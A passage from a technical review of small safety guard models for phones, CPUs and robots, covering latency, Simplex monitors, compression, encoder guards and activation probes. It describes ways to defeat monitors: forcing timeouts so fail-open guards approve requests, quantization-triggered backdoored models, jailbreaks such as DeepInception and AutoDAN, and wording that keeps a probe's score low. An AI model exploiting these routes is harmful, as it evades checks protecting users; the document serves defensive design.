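Uber allowed the guard only a small fraction of the time the application itself needs, which meant finishing 90% of calls in under 100 milliseconds. Models hosted by OpenAI and Anthropic could not meet this target consistently because of network and serving delays, so Uber ran an open model on its own servers. The fastest candidate, Qwen2.5-3B, approved only 49 to 67% of legitimate requests. Uber chose Qwen3-30B-A3B, which approved 99 to 100% and uses about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters per token.

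The 90th-percentile delay stayed between 57 and 61 milliseconds at loads of 5 to 50 requests a second, well inside the target. But the 99th percentile rose from 77 milliseconds at 5 requests a second to over 100 at 30 and 104 at 50. The accelerator was less than 65% busy throughout, so the slow calls appeared well before the hardware reached its limit.

Uber took these measurements on a single unnamed data-centre accelerator and counted only the call to the model, excluding network and application time. They do not apply to a phone, which could not hold the model's weights (about 30 gigabytes at 8 bits each). A clinic's server with a large GPU could run the model, and would probably have less queueing with far fewer than 5 requests a second.

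Uber also limits the worst-case delay by capping input at 4,096 tokens. It rejects longer inputs, which make up 2.1% of production traffic, before they reach the GPU. This keeps one very long prompt from delaying other requests, but it also blocks some legitimate long requests.

A small guard can have much worse tail latency, the time its slowest checks take. In *Reflex-Guard*, Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues (2026) built a prompt filter that uses a 33-million-parameter model to turn the prompt into a list of 384 numbers, then runs a simple classifier on those numbers. They timed it on an Nvidia Tesla T4, a data-centre GPU, using the cloud service Google Colab.

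| Classifier | Median | Mean | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 41 ms | 53 ms | 326 ms |
| LightGBM | 42 ms | 55 ms | 285 ms |
| HistGradientBoosting | 53 ms | 70 ms | 464 ms |

With logistic regression, the slowest calls took eight times as long as the typical one. The arithmetic hardly varies between prompts, and Ahmed and colleagues attribute the slow calls to data conversion, uneven GPU scheduling and garbage collection (pauses to free unused memory). They timed only 100 prompts, so the 99th percentile depends on the slowest one or two and could change a lot in a longer test. Even so, the paper's headline delay of 37.6 milliseconds is too optimistic, because it is the sum of the main components' times and leaves out these overheads.

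The filter is small enough to run on a phone, but its timings there are unknown. Heat, other apps and having to reload a model that the system has removed from memory can all slow a check on a phone. The more checks an agent makes, the more likely it is that at least one will be slow. If 1% of checks are slow and the slow ones are independent, an agent that makes 20 checks has an 18% chance of hitting at least one.

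### Hard deadlines in robots and vehicles

An extra 300 milliseconds barely inconveniences a chatbot user, but a robot has to send its motors a new command at fixed intervals. If the safety check finishes after a command has gone out, its result is no better than a missed detection. The designer therefore has to know the longest possible delay rather than the average.

The usual answer is the Simplex architecture, which long predates language models. A high-performance controller, which nobody has proved safe, normally runs the machine. A simpler controller that engineers can analyse is the backup, and a monitor switches to it when the machine approaches a state from which the backup could not recover. This check does not require understanding the high-performance controller or predicting its errors.

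In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) built two such systems with neural networks as the high-performance controllers. The first balances a pendulum upright on a rotating arm. It runs on an AMD Zynq UltraScale+, an embedded chip whose processor cores they divided between two isolated systems. Three cores run Linux and the neural network, and one runs the monitor, the simple controller and the motor commands.

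The monitor combines the angles and speeds of the arm and pendulum, written as x, into one number:

instability = xᵀPx

Here P is a matrix that Nesti and colleagues calculated in advance so that the simple controller can recover from any state where the number is below 1. When the number reaches 1, the monitor switches to the simple controller. It returns control to the network only when the number falls below 0.1, which prevents rapid switching.

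Computing this number took less than 0.4 microseconds, and the monitor runs every 2 milliseconds. The neural network's output took between 0.29 and 3.98 milliseconds to arrive, and the deadline was 4 milliseconds. The monitor also checks whether that output is fresh. If the output is old, the network has missed its deadline, and the system can hand control to the simple controller, as it would for a dangerous state.

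The guarantee is incomplete because a single bad command could, in principle, push the pendulum out of the recoverable region before the next check. To prevent this, the monitor would have to predict the next state, but Nesti and colleagues left prediction out because the timing was tight. They never saw this failure happen, and their estimate of the region is cautious.

Their second system is a wheeled rover that drives down a corridor using an AMD Kria KR260 board. Its laser scanner reports distances every 100 milliseconds, so each check must finish within that time. The monitor lowers the speed limit as obstacles get closer, then stops the rover until a person confirms that it may continue. When the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the monitor triggered a stop within one 100-millisecond period. At its top speed of about 3 metres a second, the rover can travel about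 30 centimetres in that time before it starts braking, so the safety zones have to allow for the delay.

Both sets of timings were measured on embedded hardware, so they are direct evidence about local devices. But the networks are tiny (the pendulum's has 769 parameters) and run on CPU cores. Nesti and colleagues warn that accelerators make delays more variable, especially when several networks share one. A robot that ran a guard and a task model on the same GPU would have this problem.

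Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, extend the design to a mobile robot with several trusted controllers. The robot works out while driving which states each trusted controller can recover from, so that the learned controller gets as much freedom as is safe. The learned controller was trained to imitate examples, and the robot stayed safe when the researchers introduced faults. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) proposes Simplex as the safety layer for systems built on language models and similar large models, but it is a research agenda and does not present a tested system.

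A guard model would be too slow to do the monitor's job here. Even the 19-millisecond median that Uber measured on a data-centre accelerator is almost five times the pendulum's deadline. A guard could still check a robot's plan, such as which room to enter, while a Simplex monitor handles the motion. Simplex needs a measurable definition of danger, so it can't check emails, because no equation separates safe ones from unsafe ones.

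### When a check times out

A system that limits how long a check may take needs a rule for checks that exceed the limit. In Copilot Studio, the external monitor has one second to respond. If it doesn't, the agent assumes approval and carries on. According to Microsoft's preview documentation, the agent also does this by default when the monitor returns an error, though an administrator can choose to block instead.

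Suppose a share q of checks time out, and that this happens equally often to safe and unsafe requests. With recall R and false-positive rate F, the two rules give:

allow on timeout: recall = (1 − q)R, false-positive rate = (1 − q)F

block on timeout: recall = R + q(1 − R), false-positive rate = F + q(1 − F)

The earlier monitor has 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, and 10 of its 10,000 requests are unsafe. If 1% of checks time out, allowing those requests lowers recall to 89%, while blocking them raises the number of harmless requests stopped from about 100 to 199. If 10% time out, allowing them lowers recall to 81%, while blocking them raises that number to about 1,090. On these figures, allowing requests whose checks time out looks like the sensible default.

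An attacker who can slow the guard down, for example with a very long input, can cause timeouts deliberately and get any request through a system that allows requests on timeout. If the system blocks requests on timeout instead, the same attack only makes the assistant unusable for a while. Local devices are especially exposed because their guards are already slow. With a one-second limit, the guard on the Razr would time out on its slowest inputs, and the default rule would approve them all.

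The right response to a timeout depends on what would happen if the guard had been about to block the action. A phone agent can let a weather lookup proceed but should hold a payment, and it can reasonably ask the user to confirm instead of waiting for the guard. With a moving machine, there may be no harmless way to block an action. Cutting the motor that balances a pendulum lets it fall, and a vehicle that stops dead in traffic creates a new danger, so a timeout has to hand control to something that can keep the machine safe.

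## Making a guard model small enough for a phone or a CPU

Developers can shrink a guard model by training a small model to copy a large one, cutting out parts of the network, storing its weights in fewer bits, or removing outputs that aren't needed for a verdict. They can also replace a model that writes its verdict as text with a classifier.

### How Meta compressed Llama Guard

Fedorov and colleagues combined the first four methods in 2024 to make Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4. They started from Llama Guard 3-1B, which has about 1.5 billion parameters despite its name.

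Pruning removes the parts of a network that contribute least to its output. Fedorov and colleagues cut the model from 16 layers to 12 and narrowed the largest block in each layer from 8,192 units to 6,400, which left about 1.12 billion parameters. A newly pruned model makes more mistakes, so it needs further training.

They built quantization into that training. If a developer rounds the weights only after training ends, the model has no chance to adjust to the errors. Quantization-aware training applies the rounding at every step:

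rounded weight = s × round(w / s)

Here w is the original weight and s is a scale shared by a group of weights. With 4 bits, the rounded ratio can take only 16 values. If s is 0.02, a weight of 0.047 becomes 0.04. The model predicts with the rounded weights, and training adjusts the full-precision copies until the predictions are good despite the rounding. At 4 bits, 1.12 billion weights take about 560 megabytes.

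The next saving came from the output layer, which scores each of the roughly 128,000 tokens in Llama's vocabulary. The guard's verdict is either "safe" or "unsafe" with a category code, which needs only 20 of those tokens. Each token's score uses 2,048 weights, so the full layer has about 262 million weights and takes 131 megabytes at 4 bits each. Keeping only the 20 tokens reduces the layer to about 41,000 weights, and the guard loses nothing because it never writes the others. This leaves the model at about 430 megabytes, close to the published 440.

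Distillation provided the training signal, with a larger guard as the teacher. An ordinary label tells the student only that a prompt is unsafe. A teacher can also show that it was 70% sure, which helps the student learn where the close cases lie. The usual training loss is

loss = −Σ p(teacher) × log p(student)

summed over the possible output tokens. It is smallest when the student's probabilities match the teacher's.

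| Model | F1, English | False-positive rate, English |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3-8B | 0.939 | 4.0% |
| Llama Guard 3-1B | 0.899 | 9.0% |
| Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4 | 0.904 | 8.4% |

On Meta's internal English test, compressing the 1B model caused no measurable loss in performance, whereas going from 8 billion parameters to 1 billion doubled the false-positive rate. Compression did more harm in other languages than in English. Of the eight other languages that Fedorov and colleagues tested, F1 held or improved in four, but the false-positive rate rose in six.

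The compressed guard could still take 2.5 seconds to start outputting its verdict on a phone. Since 2024, developers have tried different architectures to make guards faster and better training data to make them more accurate.

### Encoders classify without writing

Llama Guard is a generative guard. It processes text from left to right, so its representation of each token reflects only the text up to that point, and then it generates a verdict. An encoder represents each token using the text both before and after it, and outputs scores directly.

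*GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) describes an encoder guard with 0.3 billion parameters. Its input is a list of labels, such as "safe", "unsafe" and the names of harm types, followed by the text to check. A marker precedes each label. The model's output at each marker reflects both the label and the text, and a small network converts it into a score for that label. A single pass through the model can cover the safety of the prompt and reply, 14 harm categories and 11 jailbreak strategies.

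The software flags a prompt if either the overall safety score or any harm category indicates danger. Checking the categories as well as the safety score raised F1 from 95.8 to 99.0 on HarmBench, where all the prompts are harmful, but lowered it from 73.0 to 69.0 on OpenAI's moderation test set, which also includes harmless prompts.

The following timings are from an Nvidia A100, a data-centre GPU, and do not apply to phones. GLiGuard took 26 milliseconds for 64 tokens and 73 for 1,024, while the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard took 426 to 486 milliseconds. Much of that gap comes from the length of the verdict. ShieldGemma, a 27-billion-parameter guard from Google that answers with one word, took 85 milliseconds for 64 tokens, while a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard that writes a structured verdict took 421.

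*GLiNER Guard* (2026) describes a different family of encoders, also named GLiGuard. The fastest reported encoder took 19 milliseconds per request on an A100, compared with 744 milliseconds for WildGuard, a 7-billion-parameter generative guard. Larger generative guards were more accurate on replies and on languages other than English.

An encoder guard has to reread the whole text each time it checks a growing reply, a drawback these timings don't show. Each new word changes the encoder's representation of all the earlier ones, so it can't reuse its previous computation or cache a fixed policy text. A generative guard can keep its key-value cache and read only the new words. Encoders therefore suit single checks of a prompt or finished reply better than frequent checks of a reply in progress.

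### LiteLMGuard and the risks of quantized task models

LiteLMGuard, the Android prompt filter, uses a 15-million-parameter encoder called ELECTRA. For training data, Nakka and colleagues asked GPT-4o for questions it could and could not answer in each of 61 harm categories. This produced 2,440 prompts, half of each kind. The trained encoder classified 97.75% of its test prompts correctly.

On a OnePlus 12, a Google Pixel 8 and a Samsung S21, the filter's average delay was about 135 milliseconds, with individual checks taking between 85 and 480 milliseconds. Guard models are rarely measured on real phones.

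Nakka and colleagues measured the reported filtering accuracy of 94% on 170 harmful requests, asked directly and through two jailbreaks, with no harmless requests. It is therefore a recall figure, and a filter that blocked everything would score 100%. The guard caught every prompt that used DeepInception, a jailbreak that hides the request in nested stories. It may have learned to block the story format itself, and finding out would require a test with harmless stories. Against AutoDAN, which searches automatically for effective wording, it caught 94% on one set of requests and 84% on the other.

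With the filter on, seven task models gave at least 87% fewer unsafe replies on average, but the benefit depended heavily on the model. In one set of direct requests, InternLM-2.5 answered 97.5% without the filter and 2.5% with it, while Llama-3.2 answered only 2.5% without the filter.

All seven task models were quantized, and the researchers attribute the worst results to quantization. This is plausible because safety training often makes fairly small changes to a model's weights, and rounding could erase some of them while leaving the model's general knowledge intact. Such a model would answer a harmful question without a jailbreak. Earlier work cited by Nakka and colleagues found that Llama-2 and Vicuna became less robust and produced more toxic text at lower precision.

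But their results suggest that quantization is only part of the cause. Without the filter, Phi-2, RedPajama and InternLM-2.5 answered 84 to 98% of direct harmful requests, while quantized versions of Llama-3.2, Gemma-2 and Phi-3.5 answered at most 6%. The first three may have had weak safety training. Comparing each model with its full-precision version would help separate the two causes.

An attacker can also exploit rounding to publish a model that becomes harmful only when a user quantizes it. Many full-precision values round to the same 4-bit value, so the attacker can train a harmful model and then adjust its weights, without changing what they round to, until the full-precision version behaves well.

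### Training a classifier for an ordinary CPU

Da Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed recipe for small guards in *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification*. They gathered about 97,000 prompts from 24 public datasets and used Llama Guard 3-8B to label each one as safe or as one of seven categories of harm. Labelling took about eight hours on a graphics card with 8 gigabytes of memory. They then trained several small models on the labels and tested them on 5,761 harmful prompts and 600 harmless ones that Llama Guard had not labelled.

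| Model | Parameters | Harmful prompts caught | Harmless prompts flagged | Median delay on a Ryzen 5 5600X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3-8B, the teacher | 8 billion | 73.6% | 4.8% | Not measured |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, generative | 0.5 billion | 70.8% | 3.8% | 128 ms |
| DistilBERT, encoder | 66 million | 77.1% | 10.3% | 24 ms |
| MiniLM, encoder | 22 million | Not reported | 20.7% | 8 ms |
| Word-frequency classifier | Not applicable | Not reported | 25.2% | 1 ms |

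The Ryzen is a six-core desktop processor, so its delays are good evidence of what to expect on a PC or a small office server. With the software limited to two virtual cores, DistilBERT took 28 milliseconds and Qwen took 179, and a phone would probably be slower.

Da Cruz Filho and colleagues consider DistilBERT the best trade-off because it is five times faster than the Qwen model and catches more harmful requests. But it seems hard to justify for a guard whose alarms go straight to a user. At the rates found in testing, DistilBERT would raise about 1,030 false alarms on 9,990 harmless requests, and Qwen about 380. Both should raise fewer in everyday use, since the harmless test prompts often resembled harmful ones, but a 100-millisecond delay seems acceptable for such a difference. DistilBERT makes more sense as the first stage of a cascade.

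The Qwen row also combines two versions of the model, with error rates from the full-precision version and the delay from an 8-bit one. Quantization lowered the model's average F1 across the seven categories from 0.503 to 0.467 on the standard test. This model was quantized after training, whereas Meta trained its guard to cope with quantization.

One part of the recipe mattered far more than the others. About two-thirds of the training prompts were safe, and only some 1,300 involved self-harm, so a model could do well in training by rarely raising an alarm. To counter this, da Cruz Filho and colleagues gave positive examples in each category a weight of

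√(negative examples / positive examples), up to a maximum of 12.

The weights make each positive self-harm example count between eight and nine times as much as a negative one. Removing them cut recall from 49% to 26% in the neural model that needs the least compute. Adding prompts whose licences forbid commercial use made little difference, so a company can follow the recipe without them.

### Better data instead of a bigger model

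*HaloGuard 1.0* (Astroware AI, 2026) describes two generative guards, with 0.8 billion and 4 billion parameters, that check only prompts. Astroware AI put most of its effort into the training data. The developers wrote 46 policies with 2,940 subcategories and used language models to generate examples for each. The dataset has 1.26 million prompts in 46 languages. About 35% are harmful, 48% are harmless but close to a forbidden subject, and 17% are ordinary requests.

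Its main technique is to pair harmful prompts with harmless ones that use much of the same vocabulary. For example, the dataset pairs a prompt about arson with one about fire investigation. A model that relies on words such as "accelerant" gets one of the pair wrong, so training pushes it to classify prompts by what the user wants to do. The developers also applied the same disguises, such as role play or encoded text, to both harmful and harmless prompts.

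The smaller model averaged an F1 of 90.9 on seven English benchmarks, had a false-positive rate of 4.3%, and missed 9.5% of harmful prompts. The larger one averaged 92.1, but *HaloGuard 1.0* gives conflicting error rates for it. One table lists 4.7% false positives and 7.7% of harmful prompts missed, while another lists 3.5% and 9.6%, so it is unclear whether the extra 3.2 billion parameters reduced false positives or the number of harmful prompts missed.

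The developers also reviewed 1,420 of the errors and concluded that about half were mistakes in the benchmarks' labels. Correcting those labels raised the smaller model's F1 to 95.3. The developers judged the labels against their own policies, so the uncorrected scores are fairer to compare.

Two of the benchmarks, SimpleSafetyTests and HarmBench, contain only harmful prompts, so flagging too much doesn't lower a guard's score on them. The table gives F1 on three benchmarks that contain both harmful and harmless prompts and appear in both *HaloGuard 1.0* and the paper by Zaratiana and colleagues. The scores for older guards listed in both sources match, so the rows are probably comparable.

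| Guard | Parameters | OpenAI Moderation | Aegis 2.0 | WildGuardTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLiGuard | 0.3 billion | 69.0 | 85.2 | 87.5 |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.6 billion | 66.5 | 85.0 | 87.7 |
| HaloGuard | 0.8 billion | 83.7 | 87.9 | 95.9 |
| HaloGuard | 4 billion | 87.4 | 89.2 | 96.2 |
| Qwen3Guard | 8 billion | 68.8 | 86.1 | 88.9 |
| ShieldGemma | 27 billion | 80.5 | 71.6 | 54.3 |

Model size has little effect on scores here, as Qwen3Guard gains only one or two points when it grows from 0.6 billion to 8 billion parameters. GLiGuard's main claim, that it matches guards more than 20 times its size, is less distinctive because a generative guard with 0.6 billion parameters also matches them.

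HaloGuard's lead is probably smaller on real traffic. Its synthetic training prompts imitate the style of the training portions of Aegis 2.0 and WildGuard, so the tests from those two datasets resemble its training data. GLiGuard had a similar advantage on WildGuardTest because it was trained on WildGuard's training data.

### Guards that accept a new policy

Most small guards have fixed categories. *Shieldstral* (2026) describes a 3-billion-parameter guard, built on Mistral's Ministral-3B, that takes its policy as a question, such as "Does this content promote violence?". It reads the question and the text in one pass and computes scores z for only two possible next tokens, "yes" and "no":

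score = exp(z_yes) / (exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no))

A score above 0.5 means the text violates the policy. An operator can change the policy by rewriting a sentence. This approach also takes trimming the output layer to its limit, with two tokens instead of 20.

The model was trained on 54.1 million examples. Many pair the same harmful text with two questions, one about a policy it violates and one about a policy it doesn't. A threat to burn down a house, for instance, violates a policy against violence but not a policy on another subject. The model can't answer both questions correctly just by detecting that the text is harmful, so it has to use the question. It averaged an F1 of 84.9 on text benchmarks. On a separate set of policies written to differ from those in training, it scored 91.3, compared with 94.1 for a 20-billion-parameter guard that reasons before it answers.

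The model card for litert-community's *Shieldstral-1.0-3B*, a conversion for phones and other local devices, reports the memory and time this flexibility requires. The 4-bit text version is a 2.2-gigabyte file. On an iPhone 17 Pro's CPU, its memory use peaked at 1.2 to 1.5 gigabytes, and a verdict on a 95-token prompt took 2.8 seconds on the first run and about 1.8 seconds after that. The phone processed about 56 tokens a second, so a 1,000-token conversation would take about 18 seconds.

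Each call also handles only one question, so checking ten policies separately would take ten passes, or about 18 seconds even for the 95-token prompt. The question comes before the text in the prompt, so the phone can't reuse its work on the text when the question changes. An operator can ask one broad question instead, but then won't learn which policy the text violates.

### Comparing the guards

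The table lists the best available figures for each guard. Where a source gives no memory figure, the table shows the size of the weights, calculated from the number of parameters. This size does not include working memory.

| Guard | Parameters | Memory | Delay per check | Hardware for the delay | Result and test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLMGuard | 15 million | 0.03 GB at 16 bits, calculated | 135 ms | Three Android phones | 94% of harmful prompts caught, AdvBench and Behaviors |
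| DistilBERT student | 66 million | 0.13 GB at 16 bits, calculated | 24 ms | Ryzen 5 desktop CPU | 77% caught, 10.3% false positives, mixed public prompts |
| GLiGuard | 0.3 billion | 0.6 GB at 16 bits, calculated | 26–73 ms | Nvidia A100 data-centre GPU | F1 87.7, five prompt benchmarks |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B student | 0.5 billion | 0.5 GB at 8 bits, calculated | 128 ms | Ryzen 5 desktop CPU | 71% caught, 3.8% false positives, mixed public prompts |
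| HaloGuard 0.8B | 0.8 billion | 0.4 GB at 4 bits, calculated | Not reported | Not reported | F1 90.9, seven prompt benchmarks |
| Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4 | 1.1 billion before output trimming | 0.44 GB | Up to 2.5 s to first token | Motorola Razr CPU | F1 90.4, Meta's internal English set |
| Shieldstral, 4-bit | 3 billion | 1.2–1.5 GB at peak | 1.8 s for 95 tokens | iPhone 17 Pro CPU | F1 85.7, 200 prompts from OpenAI Moderation |
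| HaloGuard 4B | 4 billion | 2 GB at 4 bits, calculated | Not reported | Not reported | F1 92.1, seven prompt benchmarks |

The scores in the last column can't be used to rank the guards, because they don't all come from the same test. Llama Guard's 90.4 and HaloGuard's 90.9 were measured on different prompts, and Meta's set is private. The two students can be compared with each other because both were scored on the same test. Scores on a single benchmark can also change with the sample. Shieldstral scored 85.7 on the 200 prompts but 81.4 on the full set of 1,680.

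The delays were also measured on different amounts of text and very different machines. GLiGuard's 26 milliseconds on an A100 does not show that it is faster than LiteLMGuard, which has a twentieth of the parameters and ran on phones. Only the figures for LiteLMGuard, Llama Guard and Shieldstral are direct evidence of performance on a phone.

### What small guards lose

False alarms are most common in languages other than English. In a multilingual test, the smaller HaloGuard model wrongly flagged 68.5% of safe prompts in Indic languages and 62.7% in Southeast Asian ones, which would make an assistant almost unusable for those speakers. The larger model still flagged 60.7% and 52.6%. The smaller model also flagged 22.1% of safe English prompts in this test, five times its average on the English benchmarks. Because the larger model helped so little, more and better training examples in these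 languages would probably help more than extra parameters.

Performance on rare categories also depends on the training data. When da Cruz Filho and colleagues removed the extra weight on rare examples, F1 on self-harm fell from 0.57 to 0.20. Model size made some difference in that category, where the 8-billion-parameter teacher scored 0.68 and the Qwen student 0.54. But every model they tested did poorly on harmful advice, including the teacher, which found only about one case in seven. They attribute this to the category itself, because bad medical or financial advice often reads like good advice.

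Changing a policy is harder with the smallest models. The DistilBERT student has seven fixed outputs, so adding a category requires new labels and more training. GLiGuard accepts label names as input, but Zaratiana and colleagues leave testing it on unfamiliar label sets to future work. Shieldstral handles new policies well but is too slow on a phone to check everything.

Long inputs are another weakness. The Qwen student was trained on inputs of at most 128 tokens and HaloGuard on inputs of at most 1,200, and the phone version of Shieldstral accepts up to 4,096. A guard can split a longer text into overlapping windows and flag the whole text if any window looks unsafe. If each window overlaps half of the previous one, the guard reads most of the text twice, and every extra window adds a chance of a false alarm. A harmful request spread over many pages may still look safe in each window.

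Compressing Shieldstral to 4 bits changed its verdict on four or five of the 200 test prompts, all of which had been borderline for the original model. Borderline prompts also produce most of the false alarms. To catch 96 of the 100 harmful prompts, the phone version also flagged about 27 of the 100 harmless ones.

Raising the threshold would reduce those false alarms, but a developer has to choose it on the device where the guard will run. litert-community found that moving the same 8-bit weights from a CPU to a GPU shifted the scores more than reducing the weights from 8 bits to 4 did. This changed few verdicts at the standard threshold of 0.5. A cascade that escalates cases with scores in a narrow range would be more sensitive, and two phones running the same guard could send quite different cases to the larger monitor.

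## Reusing the task model's own computation

A monitor can use the activations the task model has already computed instead of processing the text again. The simplest design is a probe, which can add as few as two thousand weights to a billion-weight model.

### How a probe works

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. Each layer turns the token into a new list of numbers, its activations, which the next layer takes as input. The list has 2,048 numbers in Llama-3.2-1B, a model small enough for a phone, and 8,192 in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3.

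To build a probe, a developer runs labelled safe and unsafe prompts through the task model and records the activations at one layer, often near the middle. Training then finds one weight for each number in the list:

token score = w · a_t

probability of danger = σ(pooled score + b), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

Here a_t is the list of activations for token t, w is the list of weights, and b is a constant. Pooling combines the token scores into one score for the whole text, and the sigmoid function σ turns that score into a number between 0 and 1.

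For Llama-3.2-1B, the probe's weights take 4 kilobytes at 16 bits each. Scoring a token takes about 4,000 operations, while running the model on it takes more than 2 billion. The verdict on a prompt is ready when prefill ends, so the reply starts as soon as it would without a monitor. The probe can also score the reply as the task model writes it. However, the task model still has to process the prompts that the probe blocks.

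### Why averaging can hide a short harmful passage

The simplest way to pool is to take the mean over all T tokens:

mean score = (1/T) × Σ w · a_t

A few harmful sentences in a long document barely move this average. To address the problem, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, a study from Anthropic, use a moving average and keep its highest value:

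m_t = α × σ(w · a_t) + (1 − α) × m_(t−1), final score = largest m_t

With α at 0.5, each new token counts as much as all the earlier ones together, so the average rises within a few tokens of a harmful passage. Attention pooling takes a different approach and learns which tokens to weight heavily:

attention score = Σ e^(q · a_t) × (v · a_t) / Σ e^(q · a_t)

The weights q determine how much a token counts, and the weights v determine how dangerous it looks.

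Suppose a text contains a 20-token harmful passage. Each harmful token scores 5 and every other token scores −1, and attention gives each harmful token about 20 times the weight of an ordinary one (q · a_t is 3 instead of 0). With b at zero and a threshold of 0.5, the three methods give these probabilities:

| Length of text | Mean | Moving average | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 0.55 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
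| 1,000 tokens | 0.29 | 0.99 | 0.68 |
| 4,000 tokens | 0.27 | 0.99 | 0.39 |

The mean probe misses the passage at 1,000 tokens and the attention probe misses it at 4,000, which is well within what a phone can process. The moving average catches it every time but is prone to false alarms, because a single harmless token that scores 5 lifts it to 0.63 and a long text is more likely to contain one. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), Anthropic's later work on streamed replies, smooths scores over neighbouring tokens to avoid such errors.

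Attention pooling might seem to require a fresh calculation over the whole text after each new token. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, show that it doesn't. For each set of weights q and v, the device stores only the current score A and the running sum Z of the token weights. When a token arrives, the device adds e^(q · a) to Z and updates the score:

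new A = A + (e^(q · a) / Z) × (v · a − A)

### Sharing most of the network

A developer who wants more accuracy than a probe offers can copy the task model's last layer and train the copy as a safety classifier. The earlier layers process the text once, then the original last layer helps generate the reply and the copy produces the verdict. In Anthropic's version, the software ends the prompt with a question about whether the dialogue is harmful, and the copy completes the answer. The whole task model has to process that question, which slightly delays the reply.

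Another option is an adapter, a small set of extra weights that the software can switch on and off. Elesedy, Esperança and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA-Guard*, a study from Samsung, designed one for phones. It changes some of the task model's weight matrices as follows:

guard weights = W + (α/r) × A × B

W is the original matrix, which stays fixed, and α here is a scaling constant. A and B are narrow matrices that share an inner dimension r, set to 32. If W is 2,048 by 2,048, it has about 4.2 million weights, while A and B together have about 131,000. The model acts as a guard when the adapter is on, and turning the adapter off restores the original chat model exactly.

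LoRA-Guard saves memory but not computation. The adapter changes the activations from the first layer onward, so the device has to process the text again and keep a second key-value cache. On a 3-billion-parameter task model, this second pass takes at least twice as much arithmetic as running a separate 1-billion-parameter guard.

The table compares these designs for Llama-3.2-1B. The memory figures are calculated, apart from the one for the separate guard, and exclude working memory.

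| Design | Extra weights | Extra memory | Extra work per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 2,048 | 4 KB | Almost none |
| Copied last layer | About 61 million | 30 MB at 4 bits | Up to one layer of 16, plus reading the question |
| LoRA-Guard | 3 million | 6 MB at 16 bits | A second full reading by the task model |
| Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4 | 1.1 billion | 440 MB | A full reading by the guard |

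A single layer is a larger share of a small model's computation than of a large model's. It is about 6% of the layers in this model, but little more than 1% in an 80-layer model.

Elesedy and colleagues trained LoRA-Guard on BeaverTails-30k, a set of prompts and replies that people labelled for harm. On its test set, the LoRA-Guard version for Llama-3.2-1B caught 85% of harmful cases and wrongly flagged 16% of safe ones. Llama Guard 3-1B, which was not trained on the dataset, caught 49% of harmful cases and wrongly flagged 3% of safe ones.

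The advantage disappeared on OpenAI's moderation test set. LoRA-Guard caught 54% of harmful prompts there and flagged 52% of safe ones, so at its standard threshold it barely distinguished the two. Llama Guard 3-1B caught 80% and flagged 34%. Elesedy and colleagues suspect that BeaverTails has a low bar for labelling content unsafe, which would explain the false alarms but not the missed harmful prompts.

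### How much a probe is worth in guard models

Cunningham and colleagues compared detectors that reuse the task model with separate guards of several sizes, all from the Claude 3 Sonnet family. They trained on about 70,000 synthetic prompts. Half of these sought information about biological weapons, and the requests were often disguised with jailbreak templates, ciphers or other languages. The test used about 6,500 harmful prompts, including 2,500 from people who had tried to break an earlier Anthropic defence. The score summarised recall at false-positive rates from 0.1% to 10%, the range that matters most when harmful prompts are rare.

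The copied last layer performed about as well as a guard a quarter of the task model's size. Retraining 2, 4, 8 or 16 layers did not clearly improve performance. The moving-average probe and a probe that read only the last token of an added question about biological harm each performed slightly better than a guard about 2% of the task model's size. The mean probe performed worse than the smallest guard, which used about 0.6% of the task model's compute.

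| Detector | Added computation, as a share of the task model's |
|---|---|
| Mean or moving-average probe | 0.1% |
| Probe with an added question | 3% |
| Copied last layer | 4.25% |
| Guard it roughly matches | 25% |

Most of these compute figures are only illustrative, because Anthropic did not disclose the architecture of its largest model. The ranking is believable, since one layer takes less compute than a quarter of a model, but the percentages are not reliable enough for planning a compute budget. Cunningham and colleagues also warn that their small guards might have improved with more training data or distillation, the methods that developers of local guards rely on.

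The people who wrote the attack prompts were targeting different models and did not know about the probes. An attacker who did know might find wording that gets the task model to answer while keeping the probe's score low.

### Combining a probe with a larger monitor

*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) describes probes trained to detect conversations that could have serious real-world consequences. A request for medical advice can be high-stakes without being unsafe, so such probes are better suited to choosing what to check than to blocking requests.

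They used about 8,000 synthetic examples from GPT-4o and read the activations at layer 31 of 80 in Llama-3.3-70B. They then tested the probes on six other datasets, including doctors' notes, tool use and social media posts about mental health. GPT-4o also labelled the test cases, and human reviewers agreed with its labels 87% of the time.

Attention pooling was the best method during development, though only slightly better than mean pooling. Across the test sets, the probe averaged an AUROC of about 0.92, which is comparable to language-model monitors with 8 to 12 billion parameters and better than those with 1 billion. The probe needs about 16,000 operations per token, roughly a millionth of what an 8-billion-parameter monitor needs.

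The gap was larger at a strict 1% false-positive rate, where the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes cases and the best language-model monitor caught 55%. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that neither is good enough to work alone where false alarms go straight to users. They see the probe as a filter that could run at a false-positive rate of 20 to 40% and pass the cases it flags to another monitor.

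Their combined system first scores every case with the probe and ranks the scores. It then sends the k% of cases closest to the median to a language-model monitor and averages the two scores:

final score = ½ × (probe score + monitor score)

All other cases keep the probe's score. The system uses the median because the probe was poorly calibrated and tended to underestimate the stakes, so a score of 0.5 did not mark its most uncertain cases.

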